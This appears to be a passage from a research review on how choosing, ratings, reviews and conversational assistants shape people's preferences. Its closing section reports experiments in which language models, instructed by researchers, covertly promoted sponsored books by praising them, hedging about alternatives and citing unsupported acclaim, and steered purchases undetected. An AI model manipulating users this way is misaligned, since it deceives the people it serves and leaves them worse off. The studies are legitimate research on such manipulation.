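Many researchers dropped participants who chose the item they had rated lower, typically about a quarter, and compared the rest with a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. This doesn't help, because the seventy remaining guests still show a spread of 0.6, while the control group, which includes people who would have chosen the harbour, shows none.

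The same error can occur when a study uses only choices. In one experiment, four-year-olds picked one of two stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then chose between the rejected sticker and a third. They took the rejected one only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen point out that a child who picks sticker A over B probably ranks the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. Two of these rankings put C, the third sticker, above B, so children whose tastes never changed should take B only about a third of the time.

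To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen changed the order of the tasks. Half of the 80 students ranked the prints, chose between the seventh and ninth, and ranked them again. The others ranked the prints twice before making that choice, so it couldn't have caused any change between their rankings. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The older method of dropping and comparing would have shown a significant effect of choosing in the same data.

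Those students had made a dozen choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters, so they may have had little to rationalise. In a second study, 100 students made fewer choices and expected to get what they picked. The spread was 1.94 places when they chose between the two rankings and 0.94 when they chose after both. Nearly half of the apparent effect was therefore present before any choice was made. The remaining difference of one place may be a real effect of choosing, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

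Studies of reviews can go wrong in the same way. If researchers sort guests by what they booked after reading reviews and then measure how the guests' ratings changed, they will find movement towards the bookings even if the reviews had no effect. Sorting guests by their first choice, as in the reversal example, avoids this.

### Blind choices

Another way to avoid the problem is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about the person's preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be there. They then told the participants that pairs of destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick one from each pair. In fact, only nonsense symbols appeared. After each pick, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with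 a star over the one they had supposedly chosen.

Participants later rated these "chosen" destinations higher than before, although their preferences could not have guided the picks. Ratings of the rejected destinations didn't change. When a computer openly made the choice for two further groups, neither set of ratings changed. Apparently, the shift occurs only when people believe that the choice was theirs. They may be easing the discomfort of choosing between equally attractive options, or they may take their own choice as evidence of what they like.

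*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, supports the logic of this design because choices unrelated to preferences produced no artificial spread in its simulations. But Sharot's study had a small sample, and the rise for chosen destinations did not differ significantly from the change for rejected ones. In Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot called the effect "much smaller than what we usually see when we do non-blind choice". Most of the traditional effect may therefore have been the artefact that Chen and Risen described. The remaining effect may last, however. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make* describes follow-up work in which people still gave higher ratings three years later to destinations they had chosen for themselves.

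### Choice blindness

Unlike blind-choice experiments, where people have no reason to prefer either option, choice blindness experiments start from a real preference and try to reverse it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the participant to explain why they had picked it. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned at the end. In the other swapped trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

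When participants later chose again between the same faces, they reversed their original choice in 6.7% of normal trials and 43.4% of swapped ones. The normal trials act as a retest control, and a swap always works against the first choice, so the difference of about 37 percentage points is a fair estimate of the effect.

Consistency was lower still, at 43.8%, in trials where people didn't notice the swap, against 82.5% where they did. Noticing can't be credited with the whole difference, because people with a strong preference are probably more likely both to spot a swap and to stick to their choice. Most preferences also did not reverse completely. When participants finally rated the faces one at a time, the face they had originally chosen was still 0.2 points ahead in swapped trials, compared with 1.2 in normal ones.

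The trick also works outside the laboratory. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe a supermarket stall where shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas. In another experiment, people in two Swedish cities filled in a survey on campaign issues shortly before the 2010 election, and the experimenters secretly altered their answers to favour the other side. The voters noticed only 20% of the changes. Afterwards, 10% had switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other, and another 22% had gone from a firm preference to undecided. Some might have wavered anyway when asked again, but probably not a third of them, since only about 10% of the electorate was undecided in polls at the time.

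In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on people comparing pairs of AI answers, the kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Fifty participants failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate. But participants who didn't object hadn't necessarily changed their minds. Some of the explanations clearly matched the original answer, so those participants may have remembered what they liked without noticing the swap.

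Wu also told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their first answer and its reasons were still in the conversation. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 51.7% of the time when its first answer was only a label. A researcher who has a model choose twice in one conversation may therefore be testing mainly how well it uses its own transcript, so a retest control should start a fresh conversation.

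### A test with real money

Economists objected to this work because most of the choices were hypothetical, the options were often vague (such as "Greece", with no details of what one would get), and the experimenters deceived people. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, designed a test without these features, using lotteries that paid real money.

One of their lotteries gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first compared it with an obviously worse lottery, such as one that cut the chance of £4.70 to 27%, and so chose the original. Others compared it with an obviously better one and so rejected it. Since nearly everyone prefers more money to less, the choice did not depend on their tastes, and the experimenters thus decided at random who chose the lottery. Participants then chose between the same lottery and a new one that involved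 a real trade-off, a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. If choosing creates liking, those who had chosen the first lottery should now favour it more than those who had rejected it.

Earlier choices made almost no difference to how often people later picked the target lotteries. Over eight such pairs, people who had chosen the target lotteries picked them again 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a baseline group that had never seen them. The main comparison covered 586 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. It excluded 132 people who had at least once chosen an obviously worse lottery, but including them made no difference to the result.

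This is strong evidence against the idea that any act of choosing makes people like what they chose, at least for gambles with clear odds. It is weaker evidence about choosing between guesthouses, because a participant who takes the lottery that plainly pays more gives up nothing. She has no regret to ease and learns nothing about her tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic agree that choices involving trade-offs are a separate question.

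Choosing between two closely matched things probably does raise people's opinion of the one they take. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all of which had corrected for Chen and Risen's artefact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but not trivial, and the analysis found no sign that unpublished null results explained it. Individual experiments still disagree. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, for example, had participants compare the items directly and found no effect.

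### What remains difficult

Hypothetical answers can bias the measured shift even in a study with a perfect control group. Someone who will never stay at either guesthouse loses nothing by changing her answer, so reviews might sway her more than a paying guest. Or she might skim the reviews and respond to them less. Subtracting the control group's shift corrects for neither bias, because the reviews themselves may have a different effect when nothing is at stake. Researchers usually address this by picking one of each participant's choices at random and carrying it out, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic did. This is harder to do with holidays than with small lotteries because holidays are expensive.

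Regression to the mean is easier to fix but also easier to overlook. An unusually high or low first answer is partly luck, so the second tends to be closer to the average. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed how closely this can resemble social influence. They asked 13 students to rate 280 faces and told them that a black box on the screen hid other students' ratings. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved towards the hidden ones. A computer had generated these "group" ratings, setting a quarter of them equal to the student's own rating and the rest one to three points above or below it. Because the scale ended at 8, a face the student had rated 8 could not get a higher group rating. High ratings therefore tended to be paired with lower group ratings, and they would have fallen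 anyway. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen controlled for the students' first ratings.

That doesn't mean that other people's ratings have no effect. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar experiment with 54 students, half of whom actually saw the group's ratings. In the half who didn't, a face that started one point above a student's own average fell by 0.374 points on the second rating. This gives a correction for the other half:

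change due to influence = observed change + 0.374 × (first rating − the person's average)

Suppose a student rates a face two points above her average, sees that the group liked it less, and lowers her rating by one point. About 0.75 of that point was likely to happen anyway, which leaves 0.25 for the group's influence. Each student's conformity score was based on the correlation between the group's disagreement and the student's later change. Across the students who saw the group's ratings, the average score fell from 0.235 to 0.100 after the correction. More than half of the apparent conformity was an artefact, but the remainder was clearly above zero.

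Weight of advice has the same weakness, because the first estimate appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the traveller thinks B is worth about 7, carelessly says 6, and then reads reviews averaging 7, she may say 7 the second time even if the reviews didn't influence her, and her weight of advice would be 1. Asking a control group twice shows how much of this movement to expect.

A control group of that kind can't show whether stating a preference changed the later choice, because its members stated one too. The traveller who has told a friend that quiet matters most may resist the reviews to be consistent, or being asked may have drawn her attention to quiet. Testing for this takes two more groups that state nothing beforehand, one with reviews and one without. If reviews lower A's share from 75% to 55% among people who weren't asked, but only from 78% to 63% among those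 who had stated a preference, asking has cut the effect from 20 points to 15.

Tests with political surveys are fairly reassuring. A 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking for people's views before an experiment did not bias the estimated effects and made them much more precise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* followed it up with six classic experiments, each run on three samples of American adults (13,163 people in all), and reached the conclusion stated in its title. However, many people have expressed their political opinions before, so being asked once more may change little. A first-time visitor choosing between two guesthouses may have no preference until asked. Researchers can also compare how many people choose A in the groups that weren't asked beforehand, but they can't calculate a reversal rate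 for those groups, because their members made no earlier choice to reverse.

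## Experiments with reviews, ratings and other people's choices

### Choosing again after seeing what others chose

Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011), in *To Switch or Not To Switch*, tested how often other people's preferences reverse a choice by having participants choose between the same pictures twice. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $0.35 each. Some participants said which of two babies looked cuter on a product label, and others said which of two loveseats they would suggest to a friend. Most then saw four of their pairs again, along with the number of other people who had picked each picture. The researchers invented these numbers so that the majority always favoured the picture the participant had rejected. A control group saw the repeated pairs without numbers.

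The analysis covered 433 participants. It excluded 107 responses from people who gave different answers when the same pair appeared twice in a row. This check was meant to catch careless clicking, but it may also have removed some people who sincerely changed their minds.

| Second choice | Participants | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| After a delay, with other people's choices | 190 | 32.5% |
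| After a delay, with nothing new | 96 | 10.1% |
| Immediately, with other people's choices | 147 | 14.1% |

Because the numbers always went against the first choice, simple subtraction gives a fair estimate of their effect after a delay: 22.4 percentage points. The immediate condition had no retest control, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of its 14.1%. The true immediate effect is therefore probably below 14.1 points, which strengthens the finding that other people's choices had more influence after a delay.

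On average, people judged 11.5 other pairs during the delay, which at 6.6 seconds per choice took little more than a minute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people resist contradicting a choice they clearly remember making. If so, many of those who reversed after the delay may not have noticed the contradiction.

Participants reversed their choices most often when the majority against them was 5 to 1 or 10 to 1, and less often when it was 20 to 1. They may have resented the pressure, or they may have wanted to influence the result themselves. At a count of 181 to 9, one more vote for the minority moves the percentages 20 times as far as one more vote for the majority. Zhu and colleagues tested neither explanation. A simpler one is that participants may not have believed that 95% of people agreed about a loveseat.

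People who took longer over their first choice were more likely to reverse it, while age and gender made no significant difference. A slow choice often means the options are nearly tied, and people reverse such choices more often even when they learn nothing new. This result therefore doesn't show that slow choosers are easier to influence.

Both questions also asked, in effect, what would appeal to somebody else. Other people's votes are good evidence of that, so participants who trusted the numbers had a reason to switch, even though the numbers were false. They also had nothing to lose by switching.

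### Predicted ratings

Recommender systems often display a prediction of how much the user will like something. In 2003, Cosley and co-workers asked users of a film site to re-rate films, to test whether such predictions affect people's own ratings. When users saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with their original ones. When the site displayed a prediction set one point above or below the original rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

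Those users were rating films from memory, and a number might influence a faded memory more easily than a fresh experience. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore had people watch television programmes in a laboratory and rate them immediately (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011). Participants who saw a higher predicted rating gave higher ratings. This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust it too little.

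*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), a longer account of this research, reports that ratings moved in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they weren't simply copying the number they saw. Someone following Bayes' rule would also give more weight to a source she trusted, but she would have little reason to consult a prediction of how much she would enjoy a programme she had just watched.

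Participants may have enjoyed the programmes more, or they may only have reported their enjoyment differently. Someone who finds a programme fairly good has to turn that feeling into a number, and a prediction on the same scale supplies one. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that the matching scales contribute to the effect but aren't its only cause. Graphical displays of the prediction distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the distortion completely.

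Prices offer another test, because people can't directly copy a star rating into an amount of money. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which people said how much they would pay for digital songs. In the first, random star ratings presented as personal recommendations affected what people would pay. The same happened when the researchers added errors to a real system's recommendations, and when participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star raised willingness to pay by 10% to 15%. Someone who would pay 80p for a song with two stars might therefore pay about £1 for the same song with four.

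The stars in the first experiment were random, so any of these participants who paid more because of them were worse off, though they had no way of knowing the stars were random. A short sample also leaves room for doubt about how much one will like a song, since people often come to like a song only after several hearings.

The influence of ratings may disappear when people have more time and fewer songs to choose from. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, gave 1,107 people, nearly all university students, a budget for two songs at €0.99 each. The participants could listen for as long as they liked to ten American hits from 1968, which almost none of them knew, and received the songs they picked. They spent nearly 17 minutes on average. One group saw star ratings, another saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and a third got a recommendation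 after their first purchase, based on what else earlier buyers of that song had bought. None of this information significantly changed any song's share of purchases compared with a control group that saw only the songs.

The two sets of results are compatible. A rating can raise the price someone would pay for a song without making it their favourite of ten, just as a shift in ratings need not change a booking. The stars and download counts were also based on what the control group had bought, so they mostly favoured songs people were likely to choose anyway. With a few hundred people in each group and a strict test for each song, the experiment could have missed small effects. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that ratings easily override the judgement of people who have examined all the options.

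Even if predictions change only what people report, they can affect later recommendations, because recommender systems learn from users' ratings. If a prediction of four stars leads a user to give four stars, the system will seem more accurate than it is and will learn a taste that the user may not have. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an algorithm that corrects such ratings afterwards. Showing the prediction graphically prevents some of the distortion.

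### Attention and liking

A popular item may gain further votes because more people notice it, or because its popularity makes people like it more. Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to separate these two effects. They showed people on Mechanical Turk a list of 100 science stories, each with a title and a summary, and asked them to recommend the ones that reported important topics. Some participants saw how many votes each story had already received.

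Hogg and Lerman first needed to know how many votes each story would get without those counts. They used a simple model:

probability of a vote = r × v

Here r is the story's appeal, meaning the chance that someone who looks at it votes for it, and v is the chance that someone looks at the story's position in the list. To estimate both, the researchers showed other participants the stories in random order without vote counts. Stories at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as those in the middle.

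They then compared the model's predictions with the votes stories received when counts were visible. Stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes, relative to the predictions, as those with the lowest. Appeal was three times as high in the top quarter of stories as in the bottom quarter, and visibility was four times as high in the top quarter of positions as in the bottom. Vote counts therefore mattered about half as much as a story's content or its place in the list.

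Some of this effect came from attention. About a quarter of participants opened at least one full story, and they were more likely to open stories with many votes. The vote counts also seemed to affect judgement. People voted for 66% of the stories they opened when the counts were shown, compared with 50% when they were not.

That increase may have occurred because people who saw the counts picked better stories. They opened fewer, with an average of 2.5 among those who opened any, compared with 4.3 when the counts were hidden. Hogg and Lerman compared votes on the same story with and without visible counts, and found that most stories were more likely to get a vote from someone who had opened them if the counts were visible. Better stories therefore can't be the whole explanation, but someone who opens only two stories probably chooses the two that suit her best, which could also make her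 more likely to vote for them. The task also asked which topics were important, and other people's votes are some evidence of that. A participant could therefore have changed her belief about a story's importance without enjoying it any more.

Participants who saw the counts finished about 20% faster, and the final votes matched the stories' appeal about as well as before. But votes were more unequal, so popular stories gained a larger lead than their appeal justified.

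Position also affected choices in the song experiment. When all ten songs appeared on screen together, the song in the first slot got up to 5% more downloads than songs elsewhere, even though participants had listened to nearly all of them. Antenore and colleagues also tried a scrolling list that showed only three songs at a time, with the control group's favourites at the top. The top two songs then took 45% of all downloads, up to 16% more than in the other conditions. In both experiments, an item's position affected choices more than information about its popularity did.

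Reviews can also affect which features of a product people pay attention to. Liu and Karahanna (2017), in *The Dark Side of Reviews*, asked 52 students to help choose a digital camera for a friend's grandfather, who had poor eyesight and was not very good with technology. Experienced photographers had picked out four features that mattered for him, such as autofocus and simple controls, and four that mattered only to more advanced photographers, such as manual mode. A separate group of students read only a short description of each feature and divided 100 points among the features by importance. On average, they gave the relevant features 18.6 points more than the irrelevant ones.

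The 52 students instead read ten reviews of a camera. Liu and Karahanna varied which features came up in all ten reviews and which in only two. After reading, the students gave relevant features only 1.7 points more than irrelevant ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A feature gained 17 points if it came up in all ten reviews rather than two. Features on which reviewers disagreed gained about two points, perhaps because students thought harder about them. Students also gave more weight to features that fitted their overall impression of the camera. If its star rating was high, for example, they tended to treat its weak points as unimportant.

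A shift of 17 points would change the traveller's booking, because it would lower her weight on quiet from 0.8 to 0.63, below the 0.7 at which the farm and the harbour tie.

Together, three properties of the reviews (how much reviewers said about a feature, how much they disagreed about it, and how well the feature fitted the overall impression) explained 41% of the variation in the students' weights. The feature's relevance to the grandfather explained 0.2%. In a second experiment, with 99 students, some could earn up to $15 for accurately judging the camera's performance on each feature, which gave them no direct reason to weight the features sensibly. Among these students, relevance had a significant effect but explained only 1.1% of the variation, against 45% for the reviews.

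These percentages probably exaggerate the influence of reviews in ordinary shopping. They depend on how much the experimenters varied each factor, and the difference between two mentions and ten is large. The students also had to list the important features from memory, so they may have forgotten some.

In a third, more realistic study, Liu and Karahanna had 34 students think aloud while reading as many as they liked of 60 real Amazon reviews, and could use the recordings of 31. Relevance now explained 5.7% of the variation in weights and the reviews 19.6%. The features that students had named as important beforehand explained another 8.7%. Such statements had predicted almost nothing in the first two experiments, but Liu and Karahanna point out that the reviews in those experiments covered only eight features, which may not have included the ones students had in mind. Early statements about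 what matters therefore seem to predict the weights better when the reviews cover the features named.

### Where tastes agree and where they differ

Whether people gain by following ratings depends partly on whether their tastes agree. Most hotel guests want clean sheets, but they differ on whether they want a lively bar downstairs. Economists call products vertically differentiated when people agree on which is better, and horizontally differentiated when the answer depends on the person. Most products differ in both ways.

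In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) built a market of each kind, using quizzes about celebrities as the products. Their 2,279 participants were online workers in the United States, all under 30 or over 50. Each received £2.50 and could spend £1.70 of it on one of two quizzes, which paid £0.45 for each correct answer out of ten. Participants who bought neither quiz kept the £2.50 and counted zeros instead. The quizzes were labelled only Blue and Yellow, and buyers could rate their quiz from one to five stars afterwards.

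In the market where tastes agreed, one quiz was easy and the other hard. In an earlier test, people had averaged 69% on the easy quiz and 36% on the hard one, which would pay £3.90 and £2.40. In the other market, one quiz was about celebrities familiar to young people and the other about celebrities familiar to older people. The earlier test had given these average earnings:

| Quiz | Under 30 | Over 50 | Both groups |
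|---|---|---|---|
| For younger people | £3.89 | £2.38 | £3.14 |
| For older people | £2.46 | £4.00 | £3.23 |

Choosing the wrong quiz costs participants in either age group about £1.50, but average earnings across both groups are almost the same for the two quizzes. Participants gave about half a star more for each extra pound they earned. If both age groups tried both quizzes equally, the ratings would therefore differ by only about 0.05 stars, compared with 0.75 stars between the easy quiz and the hard one. A newcomer would learn almost nothing from the average rating, even if every rating were honest.

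To test the effect of ratings, Bohren and colleagues ran 14 sequences of 30 people in each market. Each person saw every quiz's average rating and number of ratings from earlier people in the same sequence. The researchers mainly compared the last 15 people in each sequence, who saw the most ratings, with about 200 people who saw none. In the market where tastes differed, they also tried three alternatives: separate ratings from each age group, ratings that stayed hidden until a quiz had five of them, and a personal recommendation without ratings.

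| Tastes | Information shown | Change in earnings | Change in share of buyers choosing the better quiz for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Ordinary ratings | +£0.43 | +42 points |
| Differ | Ordinary ratings | −£0.04 (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
| Differ | Ratings by age group | +£0.35 | +19 points |
| Differ | Delayed ratings | −£0.05 (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |
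| Differ | Personal recommendation | +£0.31 | +43 points |

Where tastes agreed, ratings raised earnings by 14%, and the share of buyers who chose the easy quiz rose from 32% to 73%. The starting share was below half because most people preferred Blue when they had no other information, and the hard quiz happened to be Blue. Ratings therefore moved people away from their initial preference, which for most of them corrected a mistake. The first 15 people in each sequence did not gain significantly, since they had few ratings to learn from. Ratings also didn't change how many people bought a quiz, contrary to the prediction of the researchers' model.

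Where tastes differed, people followed the ratings about as often but didn't benefit. In some sequences almost everyone ended up choosing one quiz, and in others almost everyone ended up choosing the other. When more of the first 15 people were young, later people were more likely to choose the quiz for the young, whatever their own age. With only 14 sequences, this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a few early customers could steer later ones. Hiding the first few ratings didn't solve the problem, because people then favoured whichever quiz reached five ratings first.

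Across the rating conditions, an extra star in Blue's average raised the chance that a buyer chose Blue by about 13 percentage points, and each extra rating that Blue had over Yellow added about 0.8 points. Responding to the number of ratings was reasonable because, under Bayes' rule, an average based on more ratings should get more weight. However, participants couldn't tell whether the earlier raters were like them.

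Separate ratings for each age group solved this, and the last 15 people who saw them earned 13% more than those who saw ordinary ratings. The personal recommendation was described as "based on previous performance of participants similar to you", and in practice it was always the quiz for the participant's own age group. It worked about as well as the separate ratings overall, and 91% of participants followed it.

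People who saw the recommendation were more likely to choose the right quiz than people who saw ratings by age, but they didn't earn more overall. Among those who chose the right quiz, people with a recommendation earned about £0.40 less. Bohren and colleagues explain that the algorithm was trained only on data from people who bought a quiz, so it never recommended keeping the money. It probably led some people who knew little about celebrities to buy a quiz when they would have done better counting zeros. A recommendation can improve the choice between two products while encouraging people to buy when they shouldn't.

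The experiment measured welfare by earnings, which avoids having to decide whether people's earlier or later preferences should count. Its ratings were also unusually trustworthy, because 97% of buyers left a rating and sellers could not fake them. On real sites, people with extreme opinions are often more likely to write reviews, so ratings may help less even when buyers have similar tastes.

Age also divided these participants almost perfectly, as the researchers knew in advance. Guests differ in many ways, and each added filter leaves fewer reviews. A traveller who knows that quiet matters most to her could still look for reviews by guests who say the same, much as some booking sites let families see ratings from other families. Her stated preference would then help her decide whose opinions to trust, even if those opinions changed her mind about where to stay.

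## Experiments with conversational AI assistants

A conversational assistant can pick which guesthouses to show the traveller and describe each one in terms of what she asked for. That could help her find one that suits her, but it also lets a company present whichever guesthouse earns it more money as the answer to her request.

### Selling books picked at random

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far an assistant can push people towards particular products. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks look through a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and pick one to receive after the study. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading language models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant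 retrieved the five books that best matched each request.

The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books that people saw as sponsored. The search page listed these at the top. One version of the assistant also showed the sponsored book first, but kept the catalogue's own descriptions. In a persuasion version, the researchers instructed the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book. A labelled version added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book. In a concealed version, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

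| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

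Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The share of people who chose them in search was not significantly above the 20% expected by chance, and the share in chat was not significantly above the share in search. Position therefore mattered less here than in the experiments with songs and science stories. Persuasion nearly tripled the share, so almost all of the effect came from the sales talk rather than the chat format. The five models did not differ significantly, but with only about 80 people per model in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

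The models described nearly every sponsored book in superlatives and wrote, on average, 67 more words about it than about an unsponsored one. They added caveats to the unsponsored books or dismissed them in a flat sentence. They often claimed that critics or readers admired a sponsored book, which might have been true, but nothing in the catalogue supported it. They rarely made demonstrably false claims.

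This neglect of the alternatives predicted readers' choices better than the praise did. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant hedged about every unsponsored book and never about the sponsored one than when it hedged about both equally. They were 12 points more likely to choose it when the assistant tied it to their tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used different ones with readers who were easier to persuade. Superlatives did not predict choices, probably because almost every conversation contained them.

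The link to the reader's tastes matters most for stated preferences. If a reader said she loved slow-burning romances, the assistant could present the sponsored book as a good match for her. But that book had been picked at random from the five, and the assistant would have had the same instruction to promote any of the others. The system used what she said to find five suitable books, and then to sell her one of them for reasons unrelated to what she wanted.

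### What random sponsorship measures

The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they suited readers as well as the others did. Without promotion, about 20% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book, and persuasion raised that share by about 41 percentage points. If nobody avoided a book because the assistant was promoting it, persuasion changed the choice of about half of the readers who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (41 of every 80).

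The experiment can't show which readers those were. Nobody ranked the books before talking to the assistant, so a reversal rate can't be calculated. The 41 points are also a net figure. If the hard sell put some readers off a book they would otherwise have taken, it must have persuaded that many more of the others to take it.

A reader who followed the assistant did not necessarily go against any preference she had stated. If she asked for a funny thriller, all five books were the closest matches the system could find, and the sponsored one may have been as funny as she hoped. The assistant influenced the part of the decision her request left open. She may still have lost something, since the sponsored book had only a one in five chance of being the one she would have liked best. How much she lost depends on how different the five books were to her, which the study did not measure.

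The stakes were low, and the session typically took about 11 minutes. People might resist more when buying a laptop, or become warier of an assistant they use every week. (Another experiment followed people through eight weeks of covert persuasion.) But a real advertiser could target particular readers, and so might do better than an assistant promoting books at random.

### Sponsorship labels

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so they don't show that labels do nothing. The comparison also spans two rounds of recruitment, with the persuasion version tested in January 2026 and the labelled version in February. The data better support the conclusion that labels leave most of the influence in place, because even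 with them, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as when the assistant merely showed those books first.

One reason may be that readers who see a label on the sponsored book know to discount the praise for it, but don't know that the assistant is underselling the other four. If the caveats about those four books caused much of the shift in choices, the label was in the wrong place. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

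In a survey afterwards, few participants said they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed it picked out the books that the system had seemed to favour. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of these books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias. The average score was 17.9% with persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealment. People who reported bias usually identified the sponsored books correctly. In the persuasion group, 80% of the books they picked were sponsored.

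Some people who noticed the promotion probably still answered no to the question about bias. Three-fifths of the labelled group answered no, although they were shown a warning and labels. Some may have overlooked both, but others may not have considered labelled advertising biased. Similarly, a reader in the persuasion group could have noticed the assistant's enthusiasm for one book and taken it for helpfulness.

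Concealment made the assistant's persuasion less effective and harder to notice. The researchers had told the model to write descriptions of similar length for all five books, which left it much less able to neglect the alternatives. People still chose what it promoted twice as often as chance would predict.

### Keeping the book after disclosure

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when offered $2, so the researchers lowered the offer to get a more even split. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between the five groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 in the chat group that was shown sponsored books first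 without persuasion, and by 1.2 in the search group, where the change was not significant.

In the persuasion group, about 152 people first kept their book. After the sponsorship was disclosed, 26 of them switched to the dollar, and 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. In the search group, 10 of about 133 gave up their book and 5 switched the other way. The search group's switches give a rough idea of how often people change their choice anyway, but that group also learned about the sponsorship, so it isn't a true retest control.

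About five in six of the people who had kept their book after a sales pitch still wanted it once they knew about the pitch. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant had really convinced people. If it had only pressured them into taking books they didn't want, they argue, those people should have been quicker to take the cash than people who had used the search page. Keeping the book may also be reasonable, because the assistant's motive for praising it is a reason to ignore the praise but not to think the book is bad.

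However, participants could only trade their book for a dollar, not for another book. Suppose a reader would pay $5 for the book she would have chosen on her own and $3 for the one the assistant sold her. She would keep the $3 book over $1 both before and after disclosure, but the assistant has still left her $2 worse off. "Conviction" is also a strong word, since more than 60% of the persuasion group gave up their book for a dollar before they heard about sponsorship.

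The averages may also understate regret among people who chose sponsored books, because about two-fifths of the persuasion group had chosen unsponsored books and had little reason to change their minds. If people were equally likely to keep either kind of book, and only those with sponsored books gave them up, then 28% of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up after disclosure, compared with 17% overall. The labelled group's fall of 5 points is harder to explain, because its members already knew which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they learned more from the explanation afterwards, which described a study of manipulation by AI, than from the labels. Some people may therefore have been reacting more to the idea of manipulation than to the sponsorship.

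The second reading, that people kept books they might gladly have swapped for others, fits this design at least as well as the first. Researchers could decide between the two readings by letting people choose again from the same books with neutral descriptions, then comparing their choices with those of a group that had never heard the pitch.

### Two other shopping experiments

An earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), showed that a language model could steer a choice between two products. Participants discussed a hypothetical purchase with an assistant based on GPT-4, which subtly favoured one product or the other. They rated the favoured product as 19% more attractive.

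Werner and colleagues report that about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. Each participant chose only once, so this figure comes from comparing two groups. It is the share who chose a product when the assistant favoured it, minus the share who chose the same product when the assistant favoured its rival. As with the books, if some participants defied the assistant, it affected a larger share than this.

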